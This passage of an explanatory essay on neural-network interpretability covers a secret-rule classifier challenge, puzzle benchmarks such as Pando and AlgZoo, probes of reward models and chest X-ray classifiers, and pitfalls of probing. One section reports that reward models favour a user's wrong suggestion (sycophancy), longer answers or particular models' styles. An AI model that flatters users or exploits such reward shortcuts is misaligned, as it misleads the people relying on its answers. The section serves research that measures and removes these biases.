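They tested the explanation with causal scrubbing. They randomised every direction except the two filters, swapped filter values that fell on the same side of the threshold, and let one filter vary freely whenever the other was below its threshold. With all these changes, the network was still right on 94% of pairs.

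That is good evidence for the AND. But the test covered only the steps from the two filters to the answer. It did not cover how the network gets from the numbers to the filters, which is what the claim about memorisation is about. Each of Casper's inequalities can also be written as a filter, such as x² − 200√y < 0 for P. A filter that computed P exactly could have passed the same test.

The 92.7% should also be compared with a baseline. Under Casper's rule, someone who knew only *x* would be right on about 85% of pairs by always giving the more common answer for that row. The original network beats that by about 14 points, and fixing attention removes about 6 of them, so attention matters more than the solvers' figure suggests.

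### Painting the rows

A later analyst found more order in the same network. Every row of the grid follows one of six patterns: all 1, all 0, one change in either direction, or two changes starting from either answer. The analyst coloured 1 red and 0 blue, and argued that the network builds these patterns from four operations: painting the whole row red, a left-hand part blue, a right-hand part blue, or a right-hand part red. For example, row 16, which is blue, then red, then blue, could come from weak red along the whole row and stronger blue at both ends.

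A single hidden unit can do one of these operations. In row 30 the answer changes from 0 to 1 after y = 20, so a unit that responds only when y exceeds 20.5, in proportion to the excess, would paint the right-hand part red. The analyst picked four of the layer's 1,024 units, one for each operation, and set the other units and everything else that feeds the output to zero. The sum of the four units matched 98.7% of the original network's answers. Part of that match may be due to how the units were selected, since there are about 45 billion possible sets of four. However, most of the other strongly active units fell into the same four families, with a small fifth family painting left-hand parts red.

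The two accounts disagree most clearly about attention. After attention, the analyst's probes identified *x* with 100% accuracy but *y* with only 78%. Fixing all eight attention heads left 92.9% of the network's answers unchanged. The figure rose to 97.1% when the analyst let one head vary normally, and to 98.9% when a second head varied too. If attention added only noise, restoring one head should not have raised the figure so much. The analyst thinks attention passes on *x* fully and *y* imprecisely, so the network identifies a row's pattern but is less exact about where the colours change.

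This would explain why the network learned the irregular bars well and made mistakes only near the curved boundaries, a result that had puzzled Casper. The bars depend only on *x*, and each row has about 56 training pairs, so the network could learn them as a table of 113 entries without computing a power or a remainder. Locating the curved boundaries, however, requires precise information about both numbers. As this account predicts, the network made no mistakes in rows without a colour change, some in rows with one change, and generally more in rows with two.

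The analyst also built a transformer by hand that painted rows in a similar way and reproduced Casper's rule perfectly. The analyst acknowledged that this shows the method can work, but not that the trained network uses it.

The 94% and 98.7% don't tell us which account is better. The solvers measured accuracy against the secret rule after swapping activations between pairs, while the analyst measured agreement with the network after setting activations to zero. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied how such choices affect comparisons between two explanations of the same size. In one task, where a language model has to complete a year with a later one, the score preferred the explanation that reproduced the model's behaviour less well in 4.4% of pairs when they swapped activations, and in 53.4% when they used zeros. (They also judged behaviour with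 swapped activations, which probably favours that method.)

Two competing accounts of the same network might both pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several algorithms could match the same network when researchers intervened on it, and one algorithm could match several parts of the network.

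### Interpolation or a program?

Casper accepted the solvers' account and generalized from it. The network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby training pairs instead of developing a coherent algorithm. If networks generally work this way, researchers should not expect to find neat programs inside them, and even an excellent explanation of a network might contain little useful knowledge about the subject it was trained on. Casper argued that theory and the difficulty of interpreting real networks both support this view, and expected very limited progress from attempts to understand larger networks thoroughly.

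Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not regard the missing rule as a failure, because they wanted to know what the network does and had worked out most of that. They also doubted that the secret rule would help anyone predict the network's behaviour, but it does. The network is 98.6% accurate, so the rule predicts its answer on 98.6% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for their two filters. Their account is more useful for the remaining 1.4%, where the rule by definition predicts the wrong answer. For example, most of the mistakes by the network with fixed attention lay near a filter's threshold.

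The analyst thought the network could combine interpolation with an algorithm. It could have a coherent method for painting rows and still rely on pattern matching to decide roughly where each colour changes.

A rough calculation supports part of each view. Suppose a learner memorises the training pairs and, wherever the answer changes between two of them in the same row, places the change halfway between them. Casper's grid has about 90 changes. With half the pairs missing at random, the learner would misplace each change by about two thirds of a cell on average, making about 60 mistakes on the 6,384 held-out pairs, an accuracy of about 99%. The real network made about 174 mistakes, so its accuracy gives us no reason to think it learned more than it could have by interpolating.

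But even interpolating along rows requires the network to learn something about the order of the *y* values, because it receives each number as a separate symbol and nothing in the input marks 16 and 17 as neighbours. The analyst found signs of this learning, since the contribution of *y* to three of the four chosen units roughly rose or fell as *y* increased. As the analyst suggested, the network seems to use a method with memorised settings.

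One network trained on a deliberately awkward rule is weak evidence about networks in general, and the image network from the same contest did learn its rule's underlying variable. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* defends the opposite of Casper's hypothesis, arguing that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms that explain the data. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) offers some direct evidence for this. It extracts simple programs from transformers trained on single artificial tasks, using RASP, a small programming language with operations that transformers can carry out. It reports that transformers that also work on inputs longer than those in training often implement such programs. A network that has to handle longer inputs can't rely on filling gaps between training examples. Casper's test pairs lay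 among the training pairs, so his network had less need for a program.

### Testing for the inequalities

An investigator who has since learned the rule could test for P, Q and R more directly by training a probe for each inequality on the activations after attention. The probes would need an untrained network as a baseline, because each inequality compares a function of *x* with a function of *y*, and a linear probe may be able to assemble that comparison from the separate contributions of the two numbers. Since *m* depends only on *x*, a probe for the remainder could memorise the remainder for each *x*, so the investigator should test it on values of *x* left out of its training.

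An intervention would be more informative because the rule leads to unusual predictions. Suppose Q and R are true and the investigator changes P from false to true.

| Row | Remainder m | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 37 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 38 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the network represents P as one feature shared by all rows, a single change to the activations should have all three effects. The investigator could use a method such as distributed alignment search to find the direction for P on some rows, then test it on others. If the network instead stores each row's colour changes separately, a direction fitted to rows like 34 should fail on rows like 38.

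Neither the solvers nor the analyst reported a probe or an intervention for any of the inequalities. The solvers' interventions moved activations along the filters they had found, and the analyst's probes read *x* and *y*. The analyst came closest by checking how *x* and *y* contribute to individual units. If a unit computes R, the two contributions should add up to the same total along the line x + y = 133. For one unit, the total varied less along that line than the contribution of *x* alone, and the same was true of another unit along the boundary of P. But the analyst judged this by eye, raised the possibility of overfitting, and noticed that the total seemed to vary even less along x + y = 134.

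Retraining could also help. Brandon and colleagues left a block of inputs out of the training data for XOR, and an investigator could do the same here with a block that one of the curves passes through. Interpolation along a row would not determine where the colour changes inside the block, but a network that had learned the inequality from the other rows could continue the curve. The analyst suggested the simpler experiment of training the network for longer, or on all the pairs, and checking whether the contributions of *x* and *y* become smoother.

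### Later puzzles and benchmarks

In many later puzzles, the investigator is told the task and only has to explain how the network does it. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* (2026), a series of monthly challenges, uses small networks trained on tasks such as finding the largest number in a list or counting distinct symbols. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center, shows how hard it can be to explain a network even when the rule is simple. It studies small networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The researchers believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. In the larger network, they worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one entry left out. Most of the remaining units were too densely connected to explain in this way.

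ARC's standard is stricter than Casper's. Its researchers want an explanation good enough to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, at least as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs, and knowing the label rule perfectly doesn't provide that.

Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle in which a solver recovered a secret rule. The trading firm published a network that output 0 for almost every input. A student worked out from the last layers that the network compared some computed value with a fixed one, but spent days failing to simplify the rest. The student then noticed that the pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a program that scrambles text in a way that is hard to reverse. The student tried several common hash functions and found that the network's activations matched one called MD5. But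 the firm had set the weights by hand to carry out MD5, so the puzzle doesn't show that training produces readable programs.

Another approach is to design the network so that its program is easier to extract. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, train a modified transformer pushed towards discrete choices, then fit readable code to its parts without knowing the target program. This helps people who can choose the design before training, but not an engineer who inherits an ordinary network.

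Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built the closest successor to Casper's challenges, a benchmark described in *Pando*. They trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts about each case. Each model learned its own secret decision tree, which used one to four of these facts. The investigator, another language model, received ten cases with the trained model's answers, sometimes along with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to write down the rule. A third model then applied that rule to new cases.

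The most useful tool was relevance patching (RelP), which estimates how much each fact contributed to an answer. The table covers models that were not trained to explain their decisions. The score for facts combines how many of the right facts the investigator named with how many of the named facts were right.

| Facts in the rule | Accuracy on new cases, examples only | Accuracy with RelP | Score for facts, examples only | Score for facts with RelP |
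|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

With four facts, the investigator hardly recovered the rule. Up to 60% of a tree's outcomes could have the same answer, so always giving the more common answer could do about as well as the investigator did. RelP still made the investigator much better at naming the relevant facts. But a tree with four facts has 15 branching points, and the cut-off for a number can differ between them, so knowing which facts matter leaves most of the rule undetermined.

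The small number of examples also limited these results, and all methods improved when given more. But most of the tools that read the models' internals added almost nothing to what the examples revealed. Zhong and colleagues traced this to what the tools measure. For five of the facts in the car-buying task, whether a fact belonged to the secret rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores beyond what the fact's identity and value explained. The same distinction explained about 2% for the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The logit lens scores mostly reflected which fact was present in the input, whether or not the model used it.

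## Do reward models and medical classifiers represent what their labels summarise?

*Pando* used secret decision trees written for the study, so any proposed rule could be checked against them. For most classifiers in practical use, nobody has written the label rule down. Reward models, which companies use to train chatbots, are an example. The developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a language model to predict the choice. The yes-or-no label records only whether people preferred the first answer, but they may have preferred an answer because it was correct, helpful or safe, or just because it was longer.

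For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the reward model computes a score, r(x, y) = w·h, where *h* is the last layer's activations at the end of the answer and *w* is a list of weights. If people preferred answer *a* to answer *b*, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that people prefer *a*. Equal scores give 50%.

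In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one reward model gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer about mitochondria and −0.92 to a long, wrong one. The difference of 2.15 corresponds to a 90% chance that people prefer the short answer, but we can't tell from it whether the model detected the error or the length.

### Six probes on one preference score

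Huo and colleagues built a benchmark, MRMBench, that uses linear probes to test for six qualities. They froze the reward model, trained a probe on *h* for roughly 10,000 to 15,000 answers, and tested it on about 1,000 others. The answers came from existing data sets that rated them for each quality. In the easier of two versions, the probe chose between two categories, such as "harmful" and "harmless".

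The table compares the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model built from it.

| Quality | Language model | Reward model | Always giving the more common answer (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
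| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively, although none ranked high on every quality. The last column makes this doubtful for every quality except harmlessness. That column is inferred from two small reward models with different base models, whose scores were within 0.2 points of each other on all six qualities. Such close scores would be very unlikely unless both probes almost always chose the more common category, in which case the scores are just that category's share of the test set. The harder version has three categories but defines "helpful" in the same way, and both models again scored 71.7% on helpfulness.

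If this inference is right, even the best reward models in the paper beat a constant guess by only 3.6 points on helpfulness and 2.7 on correctness. Accuracy may understate what the probes found, because it is a poor measure when the categories are uneven and their proportions change. For instance, helpful answers made up only 58% of the training examples.

The benchmark also lacks a label-only baseline, which here would be a classifier that receives only the score r(x, y). Helpful answers tend to get higher scores, so such a classifier might predict helpfulness from the score alone.

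Reward models with higher probe accuracy tended to produce better chatbots. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons each, used each one to train a copy of the same chatbot, and measured how often a judge preferred the trained copy's answers to the original's. The correlation between probe accuracy and this win rate was above 0.8 for every quality. For overall quality it was 0.89, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench, an established test of how often a reward model ranks the better answer first. But the ten models differed in size and in the amount of training data, and either could raise both probe accuracy and win rate. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a reward model uses the qualities the probes detect.

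The researchers also tried to identify which qualities a particular score relied on by measuring how close *h* was to typical activations for each category. That distance doesn't involve *w*, the weights that produce the score, so it can't distinguish a quality that affects the score from one that the model merely encodes. A large distance from every category may still be a useful warning that an answer is unfamiliar. When the researchers ignored the scores of such answers while training a chatbot, the win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%.

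### What the language model already encoded

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text before preference training, so it probably already encodes whether a passage is threatening, technical or long. A probe may therefore detect harmlessness in a reward model even if the preference label contributed nothing, which is the main problem in interpreting any probe of a reward model. The remedy, as with a pretrained image network, is to train the same probe on the base model, which here is the language model just before preference training.

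MRMBench comes closest to making this comparison. The harmlessness probe scored 80.4% on the language model before preference training, so about 70% of the reward model's lead over a constant guess may have already been there. Preference training seems to have added the other 10.5 points, a difference far too large to be due to chance with 1,000 test answers.

However, the paper's main text describes these baselines as reward models trained on preference data, while its appendix describes them as not trained on such data. If the main text is right, the comparison can't show what the models represented before that training. If the appendix is right, the baselines had still been shaped by human preferences, because Meta used them in training LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. A cleaner test would start with a model that had only learned to predict text, and probe it before and after preference training.

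*RewardBench 2* (2025) gives further evidence that pretraining affects reward models. It reports that a reward model ranks text from its own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data it was trained on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) suggests that preference training can also lose useful information. It compares ways of training reward models on a weaker model's labels, including one designed to preserve more of the pretrained representations. A probe for people's overall preferences was 4.1 points more accurate on the model trained that way than on one trained ordinarily. But the probe predicted only the overall choice, so it couldn't separate qualities such as verbosity or refusal.

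### Cues from the way the data were collected

Preference data also contain cues that have little to do with why people liked an answer. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for these in two data sets, PRISM and Community Alignment. For each data set, they trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets, so that each comparison was in the training data for 20 models and missing for five. They then calculated

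memorisation = P(correct if in the training data) − P(correct if left out)

A high value means reward models usually predict a person's choice correctly only if they have trained on it. The researchers trained another small network to predict these probabilities from properties of the two answers, and measured how much each group of properties contributed. The table gives the average size of the main contributions for PRISM.

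| Group of properties | Comparison in the training data | Comparison left out |
|---|---|---|
| Which language model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| How strongly the person preferred one answer | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 |

In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the answers. Some write better answers on average, so a reward model can often predict which answer a person chose by recognising the style of the model that wrote it, much as the wall network can use the chalk cross. This shortcut fails when a person prefers an answer from a generally less popular model. The reward models did much worse on such comparisons when they had not trained on them.

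Length and complexity mattered more than twice as much for comparisons the reward models had not trained on as for those they had. The models had learned a general rule that longer, more complex answers are better, and had memorised exceptions. In the most heavily memorised comparisons, the preferred answer was often brief, sometimes a single word. The models also tended to favour answers that complied with a request, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal.

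The strength of a person's preference helped mainly on comparisons in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues take this as a sign that the models memorise easy cases unnecessarily. The training loss partly explains the pattern in PRISM, because it included preference strength. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not include it.

In Community Alignment, one language model wrote all the answers, so the reward models could not use its identity as a cue. They did worse on new comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. About nine in ten of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised a trait of this group through its prompts and preferences. This evidence is weaker, because the models would also do worse on a group that simply makes up 14% of users and has somewhat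 different tastes.

The analysis measures only associations, and the researchers never altered a cue inside a reward model. They also trained the models for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new comparisons was best after one, so ordinary reward models may memorise less.

### Removing a direction from the reward

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did alter the activations. To find a direction for length, they took the average last-layer activations for long correct answers to maths problems, subtracted the average for shorter correct answers, and scaled the result to a length of 1. Calling this direction *p*, they removed it from every answer's activations:

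h′ = h − (p·h) p

If the reward is the weighted sum w·h, the new reward is

r′ = r − (p·h)(p·w)

The second term is zero for every answer if *p* is at right angles to *w*. So if removing *p* changes how a reward model ranks answers, the reward depended on *p*, although *p* may encode information other than length.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. The oldest favoured long answers, and removing the direction lowered the correlation between its rewards and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a broad benchmark. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this bias, favoured short answers instead and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing the direction reduced these mistakes.

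Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and removing a direction for hedging reduced this penalty. In three of the models, the same method also reduced a preference for answers in particular positions in a list. The largest drop in average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from any of these removals was 0.8 points, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Removing a direction sometimes also destroyed useful information. The researchers attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to each correct answer and measured whether reward models favoured high confidence on the questions they could answer. Removing the directions for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. The two models had the same kind of preference training but different base models, so the difference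 is further evidence that the base model matters.

The method worked poorly on two biases. The first was sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistake. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the models agree less with users who were right. Preference labels may well reward both kinds of agreement, since people tend to like answers that agree with them, and people are often right.

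The other was a preference for the style of particular language models. The correlation between the reward and how typical an answer was of a given language model averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Fein and colleagues argue that this preference is too entangled with an answer's content to be removed using a single direction. The preference is also close to the cue that contributed most in PRISM.

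### Race and sex in chest X-ray classifiers

Medical image classifiers also reduce several observations to one answer. "No finding", a common label for chest X-rays, is roughly "yes" if the radiologist reported no fluid around the lungs, no enlarged heart and no other abnormality. The same data sets label the individual findings, so researchers could train a network on "no finding" alone and then probe it for each finding. They have put more effort into probing for patients' race and sex, which are possible shortcuts because they may correlate with the label in a hospital's records.

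Gichoya and colleagues found that a probe could read race from a disease classifier, and warned that the classifier might use it. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied the same data and argued that the probe can't show that the classifier uses race, since a network can encode race without using it. They compare the probe to a medical test that detects every case of a disease but gives an unknown number of false alarms. If the probe can't read race, the classifier's final layer can't be using it, because that layer is linear, like the probe.

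Glocker and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence that the network used race. They trained networks to detect 14 conditions at once and compared the results for different groups of patients. In one data set, a network labelled 25% of Black patients' abnormal scans "no finding", compared with 19% of White patients'. The groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was. In a new test sample that balanced these factors, the figures were 21% and 20%, so most of the gap can be explained without the network using race.

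After balancing in the other data set, the network still detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients (72% of cases) than in White patients (78%). The gap could come from the network's use of race, or from differences between the groups that the balancing missed. The researchers also trained networks to predict disease, race and sex together, and checked whether the directions for these lined up in the activations. Glocker and colleagues recommend combining these tests, though none of them changes the network's internal representation of race and measures the effect on the diagnosis.

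*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the encoding and the use of patient characteristics separately, with 230,697 X-rays and six pretrained image networks. The researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its activations for each of ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. To measure use, they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear regression could predict from a patient characteristic, retrained the classifier, and recorded how far its AUC fell.

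| Patient characteristic | AUC of a probe for it | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to read but mattered most, as might be expected, because it can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to collect around the lungs. Across 24 characteristics, how strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding among the patients accounted for about half of the variation in these falls.

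This study also comes close to the base-model comparison that reward-model research needs. Four of the six networks had trained only on general images, yet a probe for race had an AUC of at least 0.71 in all six. The race information in those four therefore can't have come from the disease label. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a probe on a self-supervised X-ray network, trained without explicit disease labels, identified patients' sex, age and race better than experienced radiologists did. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, sex clearly affected the four main directions of variation in a pretrained X-ray network but had no obvious effect on those in a network trained to detect disease.

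The small falls in accuracy for race and sex are weaker evidence that classifiers ignore them. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after removing each characteristic, so they measured whether a classifier needs it, not whether the original classifier used it. Suppose a wall classifier relies entirely on chalk crosses. If an investigator erases the crosses and retrains it, it may learn to use cracks and load-bearing walls instead and lose no accuracy. Testing the original classifier after the removal, without retraining it, would avoid this problem.

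The removal was also only linear, and a non-linear classifier could still predict sex and race from the remaining activations, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. The researchers therefore limit their claim to linear use. When they tried a non-linear removal on five characteristics, removing sex and race still had the smallest effects.

The classifiers worked better for some racial groups than others, even if they made little use of race. The difference in AUC between the groups with the best and worst results averaged 0.071. Removing race barely changed it (to 0.070), and removing two heart conditions associated with race widened it to 0.079. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to variation between groups in how findings appear and how common they are, with some random error from the smaller groups.

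In Kim and colleagues' study, one of the two networks most dependent on race had the smallest racial gap, and the least dependent network had one of the largest. This conflicts with *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which trained separate networks on single labels such as "no finding" and linked their encoding of age, race and sex to unequal performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* also uses networks trained on one yes-or-no label, and tests for shortcuts by checking whether stronger encoding of a characteristic goes with less fair results.

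Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. In the studies of single-label networks, training on the disease label could change the hidden layers, while Kim and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on frozen activations. When they fine-tuned one network, its activations became concentrated in far fewer directions. They leave open whether the gap between what a network encodes and what it uses would remain after fine-tuning.

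## How much can one plot, one probe score or one trained network show?

An engineer can get a clear result from plotting one network's activations, training one probe or testing on one set of photographs, and still be wrong about what training on a yes-or-no label usually produces.

### Large features and important features

A plot of activations mostly shows whichever feature changes them most. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether that feature is also the most important to the network's computation. They trained a four-layer network to produce two separate yes-or-no outputs from strings of 32 bits. The easy output copies one bit, and the hard output is "yes" if an odd number of four other bits are 1. The two features are independent and each determines one output, so neither matters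 more to the task. The network learned both perfectly.

They then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for. For a feature that is true of a share *p* of the inputs, this works out as

share = p(1 − p) ‖Δ‖² / total variance

where Δ is the difference between the average activations with the feature and without it. The easy feature accounted for far more than the hard one. Its part of the variation kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

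The order of learning explains some of this gap. The gap narrowed but remained when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first. A network can also store a hard feature in pieces. Four bits form 16 patterns, and hidden units may respond to particular patterns instead of to "odd". The gap disappeared when the researchers both trained the hard feature first and counted the variation due to all 16 patterns.

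A feature that was true of 10% of inputs also accounted for less of the variation than an equally difficult one that was true of 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because they get more training on them. A second reason is the factor p(1 − p) in the formula, which is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one. The rare feature would therefore account for only about a third as much variation even if it moved the activations just as far.

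Principal-component plots can mislead because they usually show only the two directions of greatest variation. In one of the trained networks, such a plot had two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed together in each. The plot alone would suggest that the network had learned only the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, the easy output remained perfect, but the hard output fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into even later components.

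Redwood's plot of four expected clusters avoided this problem because its axes were the outputs of two chosen heads. With an ordinary plot, the investigator can look at later components, or delete the largest ones and probe the rest. In the 32-bit networks, deleting the largest components damaged the easy feature more than the hard one.

Size can also mislead an investigator who intervenes on the activations. Lampinen and colleagues could flip every answer about one feature, without changing any answer about the other, by moving the activations along that feature's Δ. The hard feature needed a smaller push. Someone who pushed every direction by the same distance might therefore decide that the hard feature mattered more, the opposite of the mistake they might make from the plot. It is better to scale each push to the size of the feature's Δ.

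Plots don't always exaggerate easy features, so we can't correct them by assuming that they do. In pictures of single objects, shape accounted for more of the variation in ResNets' representations than colour did, although the networks learned colour faster. Networks trained with Adam and a moderate amount of dropout, which switches off random units during training, ended up with a slight bias towards the hard feature.

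### Similarity scores

An investigator might compare the label-trained network with the feature-trained network as a whole instead of probing for each feature. One way to do this is representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each network, the investigator measures how much the activations differ between the two inputs in every pair. The similarity score is the correlation between the two networks' lists of differences.

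Large features dominate the differences between activations, so they dominate the similarity score. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to output both an easy feature and an XOR. Its activations closely resembled those of a network trained on the easy feature alone, even though the first network also represented the XOR. Lampinen and colleagues later found that two networks computing the same kind of odd-or-even feature could look less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple features.

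There is also no fixed similarity score at which two networks count as the same. Hermann and Lampinen compared image networks that differed only in their training run. Two networks trained to recognise shape had an average similarity of 0.624, but two trained to recognise texture, a harder feature, averaged only 0.408. Two untrained networks scored 0.619.

If a label-trained wall network scored 0.40 against a feature-trained one, we would need to know how similar two feature-trained networks are to each other. If they scored 0.41, then 0.40 would be about as high as we could expect, whereas 0.62 would suggest a real difference between label-trained and feature-trained networks. Even a perfect match on this measure would be weak evidence about a feature that accounts for little of the variation, so we would still need to test that feature with its own probe and intervention.

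### Probing for features nobody asked for

In 2024 an interpretability researcher tried to disprove the claim that if a linear probe can read two features from a language model, another linear probe can usually read their XOR, even if the model has no apparent use for it. The results supported the claim.

The researcher took true and false statements about where cities are, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The researcher then trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop of each statement. One probe had to detect whether the text either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both (the XOR of the two). This probe and those for every other XOR the researcher tried had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

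This is surprising because if a layer held only A and B, a linear probe could read A AND B or A OR B, but it could get at most 75% on A XOR B. (OR gives the same answer as XOR on three of the four combinations.) The layer must therefore hold something more than A and B.

If such extra directions are common, they could spoil ordinary probes. Suppose a layer of the wall network holds A in one direction with strength 1, and A XOR B in a perpendicular direction with strength *s*. An investigator trains a probe for cracks on partitions only. B is false for all of them, so the XOR is identical to A, and the probe uses both directions. With +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", its score for a new wall is proportional to

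A − s²AB

For load-bearing walls, the score is (1 − *s*²)A. If *s* is 1, the score is zero for every load-bearing wall and the probe is useless. If *s* is 0.3, the score is 0.91A and the probe works almost as well as before.

Probes often carry over to new kinds of input, which suggests that XOR directions are usually weak. In the city data, for example, the presence of "not" showed up in the first principal component and "Alice" in the third, but their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, though probes carried over less well from plain statements to negated ones.

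Another researcher tried to replicate the result with a different model and Amazon reviews. Probes predicted each feature with over 90% accuracy, but the XOR of two features with at most 75%. A probe can reach 75% from OR alone, so this is no evidence that the model represents XOR. However, the researcher had little confidence in the attempt, and the set-up differed slightly from the original.

The original researcher also repeated the experiment on a copy of LLaMA with shuffled weights, and took the result as evidence that the XORs don't arise merely because a large network contains many random combinations. That test is open to doubt, partly because some probe scores were well below 50% due to a flaw in how the statements were split between training and test sets. In one commenter's simulation, even random ReLU networks made XORs readable if they stored each feature redundantly. Another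 commenter argued that a shuffled network is the wrong comparison, because training favours representations that are useful for many different predictions.

The most likely explanation is that XORs are a by-product of other computations. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no",

A XOR B = A + B − 2(A AND B)

so any layer that holds A, B and A AND B in separate directions lets a linear probe read the XOR perfectly. A wall network that has just computed its verdict could be in exactly this position. A probe would then detect "cracked or load-bearing but not both", although no later step needs it. Interference is another possible route. If a network responds slightly differently to a crack when the wall bears load, that difference depends on A and B together and a probe can pick it up.

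The claim can't be true in its strongest form. A mathematical argument in the same discussion shows that a layer needs at least about 2^(n/2) activations to make the XOR of every subset of *n* features readable. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 activations at each position, enough for at most 24 features. The evidence for pairs of prominent features in this one model is fairly good, but nobody in the discussion altered an XOR direction to test whether the model uses it, and the cause is still unsettled.

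In the wall example, the investigator can also probe for a few pointless features, such as "cracked XOR photographed before noon", with 75% as the score to beat. If the probes can read those too, a high score for a feature is poor evidence that the network computed it for a purpose. This test supplements the usual baselines, such as an untrained network. The probe for cracks should also be trained on both partitions and load-bearing walls, so that it can't use the XOR of cracks and wall type in place of cracks.

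### 270 networks, two rules

The results so far could all come from a single trained network, but a second one with the same design and data may have learned a different rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses. A network could get every training label right either by counting the parentheses or by checking that they nest properly.

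The networks had one, two or three layers, and two or four attention heads per layer. The researchers also varied weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small. They trained 15 networks for each of the 18 combinations of settings, pairing five sets of starting weights with three orders of the training data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the usual kind.

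The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 conflict strings, such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but don't nest correctly. A network that checks nesting labels all of these unbalanced and scores 100%, while one that only compares the counts labels them all balanced and scores 0%.

| Result on the conflict strings | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
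|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (only counts) | 61 | 0 | 5 |
| About 55% (goes by the first symbol) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% or more (mostly checks nesting) | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Any other score | 11 | 75 | 72 |

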